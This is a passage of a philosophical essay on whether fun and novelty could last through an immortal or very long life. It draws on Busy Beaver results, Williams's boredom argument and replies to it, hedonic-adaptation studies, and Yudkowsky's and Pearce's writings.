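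For the sixth value, Yudkowsky gives a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10^2879. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the current record, from June 2025, as 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑3 means a tower of three tens, 10^(10^10), which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The record takes three steps to build. The first tower has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many tens as the value of the second. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that the record's discoverer, who goes by mxdys, had set the previous one nine days earlier.

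People proved how long this machine takes by finding rules that cover enormous numbers of steps at once, not by watching it run. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it shows that a mind can learn something from such machines in finite time.

Uncomputability also makes precise the claim that the insights don't reduce to earlier ones. If one list of axioms could prove every value of S(n), a computer could find each value by searching through proofs. Since S(n) is uncomputable, any list of true axioms fails to prove its value for some n. Blanchard and colleagues note that ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, cannot prove the value of S(748). According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a contributor has built a 493-state machine that never stops, although even a set of axioms stronger than ZF cannot prove that it never stops.

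But it isn't clear that a mind could learn these insights. If a machine stops, ordinary axioms can always prove it, because we only need to run the machine. Some machines never stop, though, and the axioms can't prove that they don't. A mind could adopt such a fact as a new axiom, but without a reason to believe it, that would be a guess. Mathematicians sometimes find good reasons to accept new axioms, and those reasons may be insights as deep as parity, but uncomputability doesn't guarantee that a mind will keep finding them.

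### Whether strange machines are interesting

Yudkowsky says the rapid growth of the Busy Beaver numbers "would seem to argue" that each new machine behaves in a new and interesting way. If he means every machine, the proof of the fifth value shows that he is wrong. Most machines stop quickly or fall into a loop:

| | Four states | Five states |
|---|---|---|
| Machines examined | 858,909 | 181,385,789 |
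| Settled by a simple check for stopping or looping | 838,066 (97.6%) | 175,373,810 (96.7%) |
| Settled by other general methods | 20,843 | 6,011,966 |
| Needed individual proofs | 0 | 13 |

The 13 exceptions are much more interesting. One starts looping only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps of apparent chaos. Another counts with Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, so it represents 17 as 13 + 3 + 1. No one designed these machines to behave this way. Blanchard and colleagues compare them to deep-sea life, which people find only by exploring.

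Even among the 13, only three are unique, since five are of one type and five are of another. A later general method reportedly settles one of the groups of five. Each good method turned a set of puzzles into a routine, so the researchers used up fun much as someone learning the Cube does.

The supply still seems to grow with machine size. There are about 33 billion six-state machines to examine, and by 2025 the researchers had written about 2,000 individual proofs. As of 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 unsolved machines, counting equivalent ones once. These figures overstate the number of new ideas, because better general methods would make some of the individual proofs unnecessary.

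Some of the unsolved machines are hard for a reason mathematicians recognise. One of them, Antihydra, starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. It stops only if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The chance of this appears to be about 5 × 10^−224,394,395, but nobody can prove that it won't happen. BusyBeaverWiki lists nine hard machines that almost certainly run for ever, and seven of them are variants of Antihydra or of another machine, Space Needle, so the nine open problems may contain only about two big ideas.

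We can also learn something about a machine without knowing whether it ever stops. According to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, a system built on Google's Gemini model found and proved compact rules for 11 six-state machines, though nobody yet knows whether any of them stops. Under Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress, finding such rules is rewarding in itself. Learning only the answer might be much less fun, since a number like S(6) is just a very large number to someone who doesn't know how the machine reaches it.

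One reader of *Complex Novelty* objected that a mind would eventually see all problems as belonging to one class and find the next one dull. The Busy Beaver problem is a partial answer. We can put all Turing machines into one class, but no single method solves them all, so there is still more to learn after classifying them. They could still feel monotonous. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who doesn't want to spend eternity on slightly larger Turing machines, and he replies that novelty is only one dimension of fun. Another reader wondered whether a professional golfer's perfect world would have holes astronomical distances apart.

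### Fun as a function of mind and information

The golfer's problem is that what is fun for one mind may not be fun for another. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, build this into a formula. They represent both minds and pieces of information as strings of symbols, and define a function fun(x, y) that is either true or false for each mind x and piece of information y. It is true if the mind is able to turn the information into knowledge and at least one of these conditions holds:

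- The mind has never turned this information into knowledge before. They call this novelty fun.
- The mind finds the process of working on the information fun, whether or not the information is new. They call this process fun.

| | New information | Familiar information |
|---|---|---|
| New process | Both kinds: watching a 3D film for the first time | Process fun: Euler finding a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, about 2,000 years after Euclid's |
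| Routine process | Novelty fun: a biologist finding a new species of beetle by her usual methods | No fun: washing the dishes |

Read literally, the first condition counts everything new as fun, including a stranger's phone number. Ziesche and Yampolskiy don't believe this, since they say people find many novelties boring. The second condition uses the word "fun" to define fun. So the formula sorts examples of fun without explaining what makes them fun. It also doesn't measure how fun something is, because a mild pleasure and the best day of someone's life both count as "true".

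The formula does help separate questions about infinity. It can be pictured as a table with infinitely many rows, one for every possible mind, and infinitely many columns, one for every possible piece of information. Fun space as a whole is infinite if the table has infinitely many true entries, which Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they cannot prove. A particular mind has infinite fun only if its own row has infinitely many true entries. They have no formal answer to whether every human row does, but they think some almost certainly do not.

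A table of which minds enjoy which things could contain infinitely many trues even if each mind enjoyed exactly one thing and soon became bored. A mind with a finite lifespan can take in only a finite amount of information, so its row contains finitely many trues. It needs only enough fun to last its lifetime. An infinite row isn't necessarily good either. One reader of *Complex Novelty* offered a "degenerate example" of infinite fun, which was to spend a year contemplating the number 1, then a year contemplating 2, and so on.

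Ziesche and Yampolskiy are optimistic about enhanced humans. They expect process fun to shrink if old challenges become too easy, but novelty fun to remain because there is always more information. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that such people could take on harder challenges. But the Cube is a problem for their optimism about novelty, because the thousandth beetle may be new information and still teach almost nothing to someone who generalises well.

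### Minds that never or always have fun

Ziesche and Yampolskiy describe two extreme minds. One, x1, never has fun, and the other, x2, has fun with any information. They compare x2 to a mind that technology has made incapable of boredom, which would enjoy washing dishes without a break.

If x2 is possible, its row alone contains infinitely many true entries. That would settle the question they say they cannot prove an answer to, but a bored human would learn nothing from it about her own prospects.

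Neither extreme depends on intelligence. A mind like x1 could be brilliant, and one like x2 might find everything fun because it is too simple to be bored. So it makes sense to ask how fun grows with intelligence only among minds with similar motives. The model above assumes similar motives, since it changes N but not what the mind enjoys.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy say we lack evidence about where non-human minds fall between these extremes. Some higher animals seem to have fun. For AI systems, they consider four drives that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. All except self-preservation push a system towards novelty. A machine built to make paperclips might look for faster methods or new sources of metal, but assuming that it enjoyed finding them would be anthropomorphic.

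They also argue that since there are infinitely many possible minds, some besides humans must have fun. This doesn't follow, because every member of an infinite set can lack a property. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, and none of them is odd. A better argument is that a mind only slightly different from a human one would probably still have fun.

### Discoveries that minds can copy

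So far, each mind has had its own supply of novelty. A reader of *Complex Novelty* thought technology might change this by letting people copy insights directly from one brain to another. The reader argued that copying wouldn't be fun because it would take no effort. Learning the slow way wouldn't be fun either, because learners would have to pretend the fast way didn't exist, and so their success wouldn't be a true victory. That would leave only discoveries new to everyone, and the reader doubted that the universe contains enough natural problems for every mind.

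In the model, if M minds share one fun space and each discovery is fun only for the first to make it, they run out of fun M times sooner. With a = 2 and b = 1, a million minds would each have to become a million times more intelligent to make up for the sharing. The Busy Beaver project shows how scarce first discoveries can be. About 400 people have posted messages on its chat server, but only 13 five-state machines needed individual proofs.

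However, people often enjoy discovering what others already know. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post remembered working out the Rubik's Cube without a book as the highlight of seventh grade. Thousands of people had already solved it, and he could have copied their methods, but it was enough that the solution was new to him. Ziesche and Yampolskiy's formula also treats information as new if that particular mind has not learned it. Copying would use up a mind's novelty only if the mind chose to copy, or had to in order to keep up with everyone else.

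## Whether fun lasts through a very long life

Even if there is always more to learn, a person might stop having fun learning it. She could run out of things that engage her, the way someone who reads the same book every day gets tired of it. She could also adapt, so that she still reads or plays with interest but gets less happiness from it than she once did. For example, someone who gets a new book every day may enjoy each one but stop being delighted to have it. Philosophers have mostly worried about running out, while psychologists have mostly studied adaptation.

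### Williams's dilemma

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless human life would inevitably become boring. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos's father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tries out an elixir of life on her. By the time of the play she is 342 and has been 42 for three centuries. Everything has become joyless to her. She refuses another dose of the elixir and dies. (Williams seems to have got her age wrong. In *Immortality and Boredom*, the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin (2014) give it as 337, of which she has spent 300 years at 37.)

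Williams explains Elina's state by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire only makes sense if one is going to stay alive, as when someone who hopes to die soon still wants painkillers in the meantime. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel, gives a person a reason to stay alive. Elina has no categorical desires left, because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her.

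Williams sets two conditions for wanting to live for ever. The person who survives has to be me, and her life has to appeal to me now, given my present aims. Together they create a dilemma:

- If my character stays the same, only a limited range of things can interest me, and I will eventually be bored with all of them.
- If my character keeps changing, new things may interest me, but the survivor may no longer be me, or may live for things that I don't care about.

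Williams meant this to apply to everyone. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find that implausible and quote the philosopher Connie Rosati, who points out that some people find nearly everything interesting and others are content with very little. They also think 300 years is far too short for anyone to be sure of running out of projects.

### Pleasures that come back

Fischer had already replied to Williams in 1994. As Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarizes the reply, Williams overlooked the difference between self-exhausting and repeatable pleasures. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again. But people can enjoy good food, music and sex again and again if they space them out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Fischer claims only that such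 pleasures could give an immortal some reason to carry on, not that they are all that matters in life.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add that many projects never run out. New diseases keep appearing, and by the time a reader has finished every interesting novel, others will have written more. They suspect that pessimists picture life as a library with a large but fixed number of books.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts that a very old mathematician could always find a problem she hasn't solved, but he thinks it would no longer be new in a way that engaged her. More problems wouldn't help if they all seemed alike, just as a thousandth beetle offers little new to a biologist who generalises well. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin have a better reply, that people don't go to a painting or a friend only for insights. It would be bizarre for someone to say they had had many friends and got everything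 there was to get from them.

This reply works best for pleasures that few people would call fun. Water and prayer may please someone forever without absorbing her in an activity. If fun came only from learning, it could run out even if Fischer is right that pleasure lasts. Dancing and games with friends support him better, because most people would call them fun and many keep enjoying them for decades after they stop improving.

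### A rotation with no end date

Some experiments suggest that enjoyment recovers with rest. In 2008, Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis found that people enjoyed a massage more if it had a break in the middle, although people expected a break to make it worse. People also seem to overestimate how dull repetition will be. In studies that Ed O'Brien published in 2019, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The second group's enjoyment often fell, but it stayed higher than the first group had predicted. This is a reason to distrust confident guesses about what an immortal would find tedious, including Williams's.

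A simple model shows what recovery could do over a long life. Suppose that a day spent on an activity uses up all of its enjoyment, which then recovers. After a rest of length t, it is back to this fraction of its full value:

1 − e^(−t/T)

T, which sets the speed of recovery, is one year in this example. A person with 365 activities who does a different one each day returns to each after a year, when it has recovered to 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. With 1,095 activities, she returns to each after three years, when it has recovered to 95 per cent. Every round after the first is equally good, so a finite list of activities can supply fun indefinitely.

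A longer list could lower her average, because she would presumably start with her favourites. This would happen if the 730 extra activities were less than about half as enjoyable as the first 365.

The result depends much more on how enjoyment recovers:

| Assumption | 365 activities | 1,095 activities |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery, T of one year | 63% | 95% |
| Full recovery, T of ten years | 10% | 26% |
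| T of one year, but each repetition permanently removes 1% (after 1,000 years) | 0.003% | 3% |

The last row is close to Williams's view. A permanent loss of 1 per cent with each repetition would be hard to notice from one to the next, but it would eventually ruin every activity on the list. The dispute between Williams and Fischer is therefore partly about whether recovery is complete, and no experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

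Ordinary life gives us a rough upper limit on how fast some pleasures fade with repetition. A person of 55 has eaten about 20,000 breakfasts. If she still enjoys breakfast at least half as much as she ever did, each one has reduced her enjoyment by at most 0.0035 per cent on average. At that rate, a pleasure repeated once a year would fade by only about 3 per cent in a thousand years. But hunger restores the appeal of breakfast every night, so the estimate may not apply to pleasures such as detective stories, which nothing renews as reliably.

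Stories become fresh again largely because we forget them, so someone who improved her memory might lengthen T for novels and puzzles but not for meals. The model also assumes that activities are independent, so a day of bridge doesn't make whist less fresh. A mind that sees what the two card games have in common may tire of both at once, and its list of 365 activities might contain only 50 distinct ones.

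### Minds that must repeat themselves

A mind of fixed size must repeat itself if it runs for long enough. A mind that stores n bits has 2^n possible states, so after 2^n changes of state it must have repeated at least one. If it is deterministic and nothing outside affects it, it will then repeat the same sequence forever. This is not an urgent problem, since a mind with 10^15 bits has so many possible states that writing out the number would take about 300 trillion digits.

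Exact repetition can't make anyone feel bored, because a mind that returns to an earlier state has only the memories it had the first time and finds everything as fresh as before. Whether the repeated years are worth less is a separate question. Perry (2013), in *Deconstructing Deathism*, refuses to call such an existence immortality because it contains only a finite number of experiences.

Perry concludes that an immortal has to keep growing. But then her early memories take up an ever smaller share of her mind, until her first century is perhaps a trillionth of what she knows. He calls this dilution, and suggests scheduling time to revisit the past. If she spent half of that time on her first century, a quarter on her second and so on, the fortieth century would get only about three thousandths of a second in every hundred years. Perry therefore prefers a schedule that falls off more slowly,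 giving the nth century this share:

c × (1/(n + c − 1) − 1/(n + c))

The shares never add up to more than 1, however many centuries there are. With c = 10, the first century gets about 9 per cent and the fortieth about 0.4 per cent. If she spends a tenth of her life on old memories, she spends about 15 days in every hundred years on the fortieth century.

So the schedule guarantees time for old memories even as a person keeps growing. But we don't know whether 15 days per century would be enough to keep someone the same person, so Perry's way of avoiding repetition runs into the second half of Williams's dilemma.

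### Changing without being replaced

1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) answers the second half of the dilemma by comparing becoming immortal to growing up. A toddler has good reason to live into adulthood, even though she will then care about things she would never consider now. If so, we could have good reason to become immortals whose desires we don't share. The comparison suggests that Williams's second condition is too strict, since the toddler may not meet it if adult life doesn't appeal to her at all.

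Even an ordinary life contains a good deal of this change, and few people would say that it amounts to death. Perry describes how the theologian John Hick read a diary he had kept at fifteen. Hick knew the diary was his and remembered some of the events, but he felt he was following someone else's career, with interest and sympathy.

Gradual change also makes the second condition easier to meet. Yudkowsky wants to live one more day, and expects to want the same tomorrow. He doesn't need to picture himself in ten thousand years, because at each stage he would only need to care about the next. But a person might still have reason to refuse the changes, however small each step, if she knew she would end up like Peer, in love with table legs.

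### What Williams's defenders claim now

Williams thought that only something that made boredom unthinkable could make eternity worth having. Burley (2009) reports that Fischer considers this too strict, since nobody applies that standard to an ordinary life.

Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, defends a more modest version of Williams's argument. It needs to show only that we might run out of things to live for, because anyone who did would have died too late. A. G. Gorman also defends a weaker claim, that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but none of us has good reason to bet on being one of them.

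These arguments are strongest if the choice is irrevocable. Elina was able to stop, because she had to take the elixir again to go on living. If people could extend their lives a century at a time, they could find out whether they were Gorman's fortunate exceptions while risking a century of boredom rather than an eternity. They would still face some risk, because a person could become too indifferent to make the choice.

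A misfortune that is always possible in an infinite life also need not ever happen. Perry considers a 1 per cent chance each year of seriously wanting to die. If the chance never changes, this is almost certain to happen within a thousand years. But if people learn to halve the chance every century, the probability that it ever happens is about 77 per cent, and nearly all of that falls in the first thousand years. The halving is Perry's assumption, so the example shows only that Williams can't prove that everyone will end up bored just from the fact that boredom is always possible.

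Another worry is that immortals would still care about things but never get round to doing them. The philosopher Todd May points out that an immortal could be a philosopher first and a novelist later, and he thinks that many activities and friendships would mean less if there were always more time. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this applies only to people who cannot die. Someone who was merely immune to ageing and disease could still die in an accident. They cite an estimate by the biologist Steven Austad that such people would live for 5,775 years on average. That may be short enough to keep some urgency, though many people already put off learning the piano because they expect to live for a few more decades. In any case, plenty of fun, such as playing cards, needs no deadline.

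Philosophers still disagree about whether a very long life would become boring. In *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, Stephen Cave raises boredom as an objection to Fischer's view that radically longer lives could be both desirable and recognisably human. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side of an earlier round of the debate had firm grounds for its claims. That still seems right about eternity, but the case for inevitable boredom looks weak for lives of a few centuries.

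### Boredom in lives of ordinary length

Studies of adults mostly find less boredom among the old than the young, whereas we might expect more if people steadily used up what interested them. In 2017, Alycia Chin and colleagues analysed 1.1 million experience-sampling reports from 3,867 American adults. About 63 per cent of them reported boredom at least once in ten days, and younger adults reported it more than older ones. Questionnaires by Leonard Giambra and colleagues in 1992 also showed boredom declining over most of adult life.

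This counts against the idea that life stops being interesting within a normal lifespan. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen later. Younger people may be more bored because they have less control over their time, and older people may have learned to avoid what bores them. Chin and colleagues compared different people at different ages, so they could not track how anyone's boredom changed from youth to old age. Nobody has lived beyond 122, and a healthy person of 300 might respond to time differently from anyone in these studies.

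### Felt boredom and objective boringness

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem and people can redesign their own minds. *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today* describes human nature there as "entirely malleable". People in such a world could remove the feeling of boredom. Bostrom distinguishes this feeling from objective boringness. A life or activity is objectively boring if it lacks real interest, whether or not anyone feels bored by it. His example is Peer, whose life may be boring in this sense even though he never feels bored.

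Bostrom also explains how interest could decline over a long life, even if every year is pleasant. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes him telling his audience that they will probably never find his lectures as interesting as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby has had few experiences, so each new one adds a lot relative to what came before. An adult makes slower progress in percentage terms, but Bostrom suggests that thinking at a more sophisticated level may make up for this.

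Whether a very long life becomes less interesting may depend on whether we measure learning as a percentage of what a person already knows or as an absolute amount. Suppose that a person learns the same amount every year. Her second year doubles what she knows, her 51st adds 2 per cent and her 1,001st adds 0.1 per cent. If a year's interest is proportional to the percentage, the 900 years from age 100 to 1,000 contain only about as much interest as the 90 years from 10 to 100. Her life gets steadily less interesting, although total interest never stops growing. If interest depends on the absolute amount learned, every year is equally interesting. Nobody has shown which measure is right. Nostalgia for childhood is poor evidence for percentages because, as Bostrom points out, we may miss childhood because somebody looked after us and we had all day to play.

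Bostrom offers several consolations. One is that some things may be less interesting but more renewable. Decades of study might exhaust what a person can get out of Shakespeare, but she can always make another cup of tea. Bostrom suggests that her 162,330th cup might be worth no less than one she drank a century earlier. Another consolation is that a life without further growth might resemble a kaleidoscope, which keeps making new patterns from the same pieces.

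According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom also suggests that people who had run out of art could slightly change their standards of interest and learn to appreciate finer distinctions. This fits poorly with the idea that some things are objectively boring. If people can make art interesting again by adjusting what interests them, then interest depends at least partly on the mind, and Peer could say that he has done the same with table legs. To resist this, Bostrom would need to count some changes of standard as learning to see what is there and others as cheating. An art student who learns to tell two brushstrokes apart can reasonably claim to have learned to see what is there, because the brushstrokes do differ.

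### What happened to the lottery winners

A person who always has something absorbing to do might still adapt to it. The best-known evidence for hedonic adaptation, the return of felt happiness towards its earlier level after a good or bad change, comes from a small study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman in 1978. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois lottery, 22 people who lived in the same areas and 29 people whom accidents had paralysed. The answers were on a scale from 0 to 5:

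| | Lottery winners | Comparison group | Accident victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present happiness | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Pleasure in everyday activities | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

The accident victims in this study were clearly less happy than the winners, though people often retell it as if the two groups ended up equally happy. The winners were only slightly happier than the comparison group, but with 22 people in each of these groups, the study could easily have missed a larger benefit. It also took no measurements before the win or the accident. The winners' lower rating of everyday pleasures is the result most relevant to fun. It might mean that a huge win makes breakfast or a chat with a friend seem dull by contrast.

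Later studies are much larger. In 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported on a survey of more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players, 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less or nothing, and the difference did not fade over more than a decade. The effect on how happy they felt was significantly smaller. Richard Lucas and colleagues found in 2003 that Germans who married became more satisfied at first and then, on average, returned to roughly where they had started. But in 2007, Lucas reported that 679 Germans, followed for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, grew substantially less satisfied and showed little sign of recovering.

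People adapt to some changes and not to others, so the original claim that they always return to the same level is wrong. The Swedish result is less encouraging for fun than it first appears, because fun is closer to how people feel in the moment than to how satisfied they are with their lives.

People may also adapt less to new activities than to new circumstances. In 2006, Kennon Sheldon and Sonja Lyubomirsky found that students who had started a new activity or goal kept more of their gain in happiness than students whose circumstances had improved. A plausible reason is that an activity such as tennis varies each time, while a new flat stays the same. The studies were short and relied on students' own reports, so they don't show that the effect could last for a century.

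### Improving by 10 per cent a year

Yudkowsky asked whether people could improve their lives faster than they got used to the improvements. He tested this with half-joking calculations about having the best orgasm of one's life every year, each 10 per cent better than the previous best.

Suppose that an orgasm releases a microgram of neurotransmitters with the density of water. A ball of such material would collapse into a black hole at about 10^8 times the mass of the sun, which is 10^47 micrograms. Growth of 10 per cent a year uses up a factor of 10^47 in:

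ln(10^47) / ln(1.1) ≈ 1,135 years

A mind running on a computer could store its pleasure as a number instead. The standard 64-bit format can represent numbers up to about 10^308, but 10 per cent a year exhausts even that in about 7,440 years. Asking for less buys time roughly in proportion:

| Yearly improvement | Years to use up 10^47 | Years to use up 10^308 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,135 | 7,440 |
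| 1% | 10,900 | 71,300 |
| 0.1% | 108,000 | 710,000 |

On Austad's estimate, about four in five people who were immune to ageing and disease would live long enough to reach the black hole.

Yudkowsky's more serious version concerns the size of the mind. If fun grows as the cube of brain size and people demand 2 per cent more fun each year, the brain must grow tenfold every 350 years. With about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, he gets a limit of around 28,000 years. That figure assumes the brain starts as a single atom. Starting from a human brain, which contains about 10^26 atoms, lowers the limit to about 19,000 years. The true limit would be shorter still, because nobody could collect matter from farther away than light can travel in that time.

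These sums show that no finite supply can support steady percentage growth for long, but people may not need growth of that kind. Someone content to add a tenth of her starting level each year would be at about 114 times that level after 1,135 years. The person in the rotation example needs no growth, since her enjoyment depends on rest. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested avoiding the problem by lowering people's pleasure too slowly for them to notice, then raising it in large, noticeable steps. They could then feel life improving again and again without it getting better overall.

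### Why a larger number need not be more pleasure

Yudkowsky raises the possibility that a digital mind could have more pleasure just by storing a larger number, but he doesn't assume that it would work. He points out that flipping a single bit in a 64-bit floating-point number could make someone 10^154 times happier, and that flipping the sign bit would turn all of that pleasure into suffering. The format also keeps only about 16 significant digits, so after fewer than 400 years of growth at 10 per cent a year, the person's original pleasure would be too small to register in the total.

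Suppose a program always chooses the activity with the highest pleasure number. Multiplying all the numbers by a million wouldn't change its choices, because the activities would stay in the same order. As with ratings of fun, a larger number alone doesn't show that there is more of anything. The larger number would also have to affect the rest of the mind, for example by holding attention more strongly, and even then we would need a theory of which effects are felt.

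Yudkowsky considers whether pleasure needs a certain amount of machinery, such as one neuron for each unit of pleasure. If it does, large pleasures would require large brains, and the limits on matter would also limit pleasure. We don't know enough about how brains produce feelings to say whether this is true.

Weber's law complicates the calculation further. It holds that the smallest change people notice in a stimulus is a fixed proportion of the original. Someone carrying 10 kilograms might notice an extra 200 grams, while someone carrying 50 might need an extra kilogram. If pleasure works similarly and the smallest noticeable improvement is 10 per cent, then 1,135 years of growth consist of 1,135 barely noticeable steps. The person's pleasure grows by the same small amount each year when measured in these steps, and the factor of 10^47 describes the signal in her brain more than how good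 she feels.

### Raising the baseline

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce argues that biotechnology should eventually abolish suffering and raise the level of happiness to which people naturally return. People would need to make this change only once. As an illustration, he has compared today's range of feelings, from −10 to +10, with a future range from +70 to +100. People would still adapt to good and bad news, but they would return to a level far above today's best moments.

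Pearce's proposal differs from wireheading as people usually imagine it because he wants to keep the ups and downs. Unlike someone in uniform bliss, a person in his future would still feel better after an interesting conversation than after a dull one, and so would have a reason to look for the interesting one.

The proposal has some support from genetics. Twin studies suggest that happiness is partly heritable. Yudkowsky mentions estimates of up to 80 per cent, but the highest figures refer only to the stable part of happiness. A 2015 meta-analysis by Meike Bartels put the heritability of well-being at about 36 per cent. Heritability describes differences between people now living, so these figures are evidence that genes matter, but not of how far anyone could raise the baseline. The case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, shows that unusual levels are possible. Researchers reported in 2019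 that she had a rare mutation, felt very little pain and had the lowest score on a common anxiety scale. She often burned herself without noticing. However, she is a single case, and a lack of anxiety does not imply a great capacity for pleasure.

One objection is that happiness depends on contrast, so a life between +70 and +100 would soon feel like a life between −10 and +10. Naturally cheerful people are evidence against this, since they don't seem to need regular misery to stay cheerful. But the difference between them and other people is tiny compared with the change Pearce proposes. Another objection came from a reader of Yudkowsky's, who said that a low baseline drove them to create things. If people made themselves happier and stopped wanting to create anything, they would lose some of their fun. Pearce expects the remaining ups and downs to keep people motivated, which is plausible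 but untested at the levels he proposes.

Yudkowsky normally prefers to imagine changing the world before changing minds, but if people drift back to a genetically fixed level of happiness whatever happens to them, he would delete that mechanism without hesitation. Deleting it would prevent this adaptation, but people could still run out of absorbing things to do. A person with Pearce's high baseline of happiness could be extremely happy with nothing absorbing to do, but she would not be having fun.

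## Whether a future with little fun would be worse

To decide whether people as happy as Pearce imagines would miss anything important by having little fun, we can compare three imaginary futures. Each has the same number of people and no war, poverty or disease.

- In the quiet future, people are safe and content. They have friends and nothing hurts, but they do much the same things every day and nothing excites them.
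- In the blissful future, everyone relives the same superb hour over and over, forgetting it each time.
- In the varied future, people learn, compete, build things and fall in love. They also fail quite often and get frustrated.

The quiet future has the least fun. Under the working definition, the blissful future has plenty of fun if people spend the superb hour playing an absorbing game, but none if they spend it lying on a pillow. The version with the game lets us ask whether repetition is bad even when it is fun.

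### What the theories of well-being say

| | Quiet | Blissful | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good | Best | Between the two, unless there is a lot of frustration |
| Desire satisfaction | Good if people want a quiet life | Good if people want this bliss | Good, but some desires fail |
| Objective lists | Friendship, but little achievement | Pleasure and little else | Best |

Suppose an hour of quiet life is worth 3 on some scale of pleasure, an hour of bliss is worth 10, and hours in the varied future range from −4 to 9 with an average of 6. A hedonist would rank the blissful future first and the quiet one last. If frustration lowered the varied future's average below 3, she would rank that future last, because she values fun only for the pleasure in it.

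Under desire-satisfaction theories, the ranking of these futures depends on what the people in them want. If people in the quiet future want only quiet, they get everything they want, while people in the varied future have some unmet desires. A society that can design its members could therefore score well by giving them desires that are easy to satisfy. Theories that count only informed desires avoid some of this problem, but applying them requires knowing what these people would want if they had tried all three lives.

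Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, point out that theories of wellbeing mostly agree about how to help people today, because money, education and health are good for people on any of them. But the theories disagree once a civilisation can design its own members. Filling the future with "happiness machines" would lose almost everything of value if an objective-list theory is true. If only pleasure matters, a future full of striving and friendship would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

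### Boredom as something to value

Yudkowsky would reject the blissful future. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He uses "boredom" to mean a preference for "a steady trickle of mid-level novelty", and he thinks this preference is a terminal value.

He specifies the middle level because he doesn't want boredom to apply to low-level operations such as breathing or the workings of the visual cortex. People also shouldn't tire of thinking or of caring about other minds, because these leave room for an immense range of particular thoughts and relationships. Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* falls in between, and he thinks that repeating it forever should bore us, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time.

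Yudkowsky's example of the top level is a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game as new. Then it becomes able to watch its own program and sees that it evaluates every position with the same code. Yudkowsky admits to a "small unreasonable fear" that understanding intelligence would spoil his own life in this way. He doesn't expect it to, because he already knows the rule for updating beliefs on evidence and still enjoys learning.

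He argues that boredom is a terminal value by comparing it with sex. Evolution presumably gave our ancestors boredom because it made them explore, but people now seek novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception. A mind with other goals might explore only as much as those goals required. His example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine whose only goal is more paperclips. It would do a lot of research at first, then less as discoveries became rarer, and would spend the rest of time using the best method it had found.

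A simple calculation shows how little exploring such a mind might do. Suppose that it will live for a million days and never tires of anything. The value of a day spent on each activity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The mind tries n activities for one day each and then sticks with the best. The trial days are worth 5 on average and the best activity is worth about 10n/(n + 1), so the expected total is

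5n + (1,000,000 − n) × 10n/(n + 1)

This is highest when n is about 1,400. The mind explores for less than four years and then does the same thing for more than 2,700 years. If it lived a hundred times as long, it would explore only about ten times as long, so the share of its life spent exploring would fall from 0.14 per cent to 0.014 per cent.

Critics reply that nearly any capable mind would develop something like boredom, because getting stuck in a routine is a common way to fail. This is plausible in a changing world, where the best activity may not stay the best. But such a mind would explore only when it expected to gain from it, and would never prefer a new activity it valued at 9 to a familiar one it valued at 10. Yudkowsky gives an evolved alien species a medium chance of sharing our kind of boredom, and a paperclip maximiser a low one.

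He imagines that aliens without boredom might spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, while unconscious AIs searched for a better one. Boredom could also be too strong. Aliens who tired of things much faster than we do might watch one day of one human life and feel no need to see more. Their civilisation would look chaotic to us, because nobody would play a game long enough to get good at it.

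In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes a mind that has almost all human values except boredom and spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". He thinks losing this one value would be enough to make the future worthless. The argument about exploration gives us reason to think that other minds might not care about novelty, but it doesn't support his conclusion. We could accept the argument and still think that a mind replaying a wonderful experience has a good life.

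### People who repeat what works

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He said plenty of people are happy to keep winning by the same method year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. When they want a new car every year, he said, it is for status, and they don't expect to learn anything from it.

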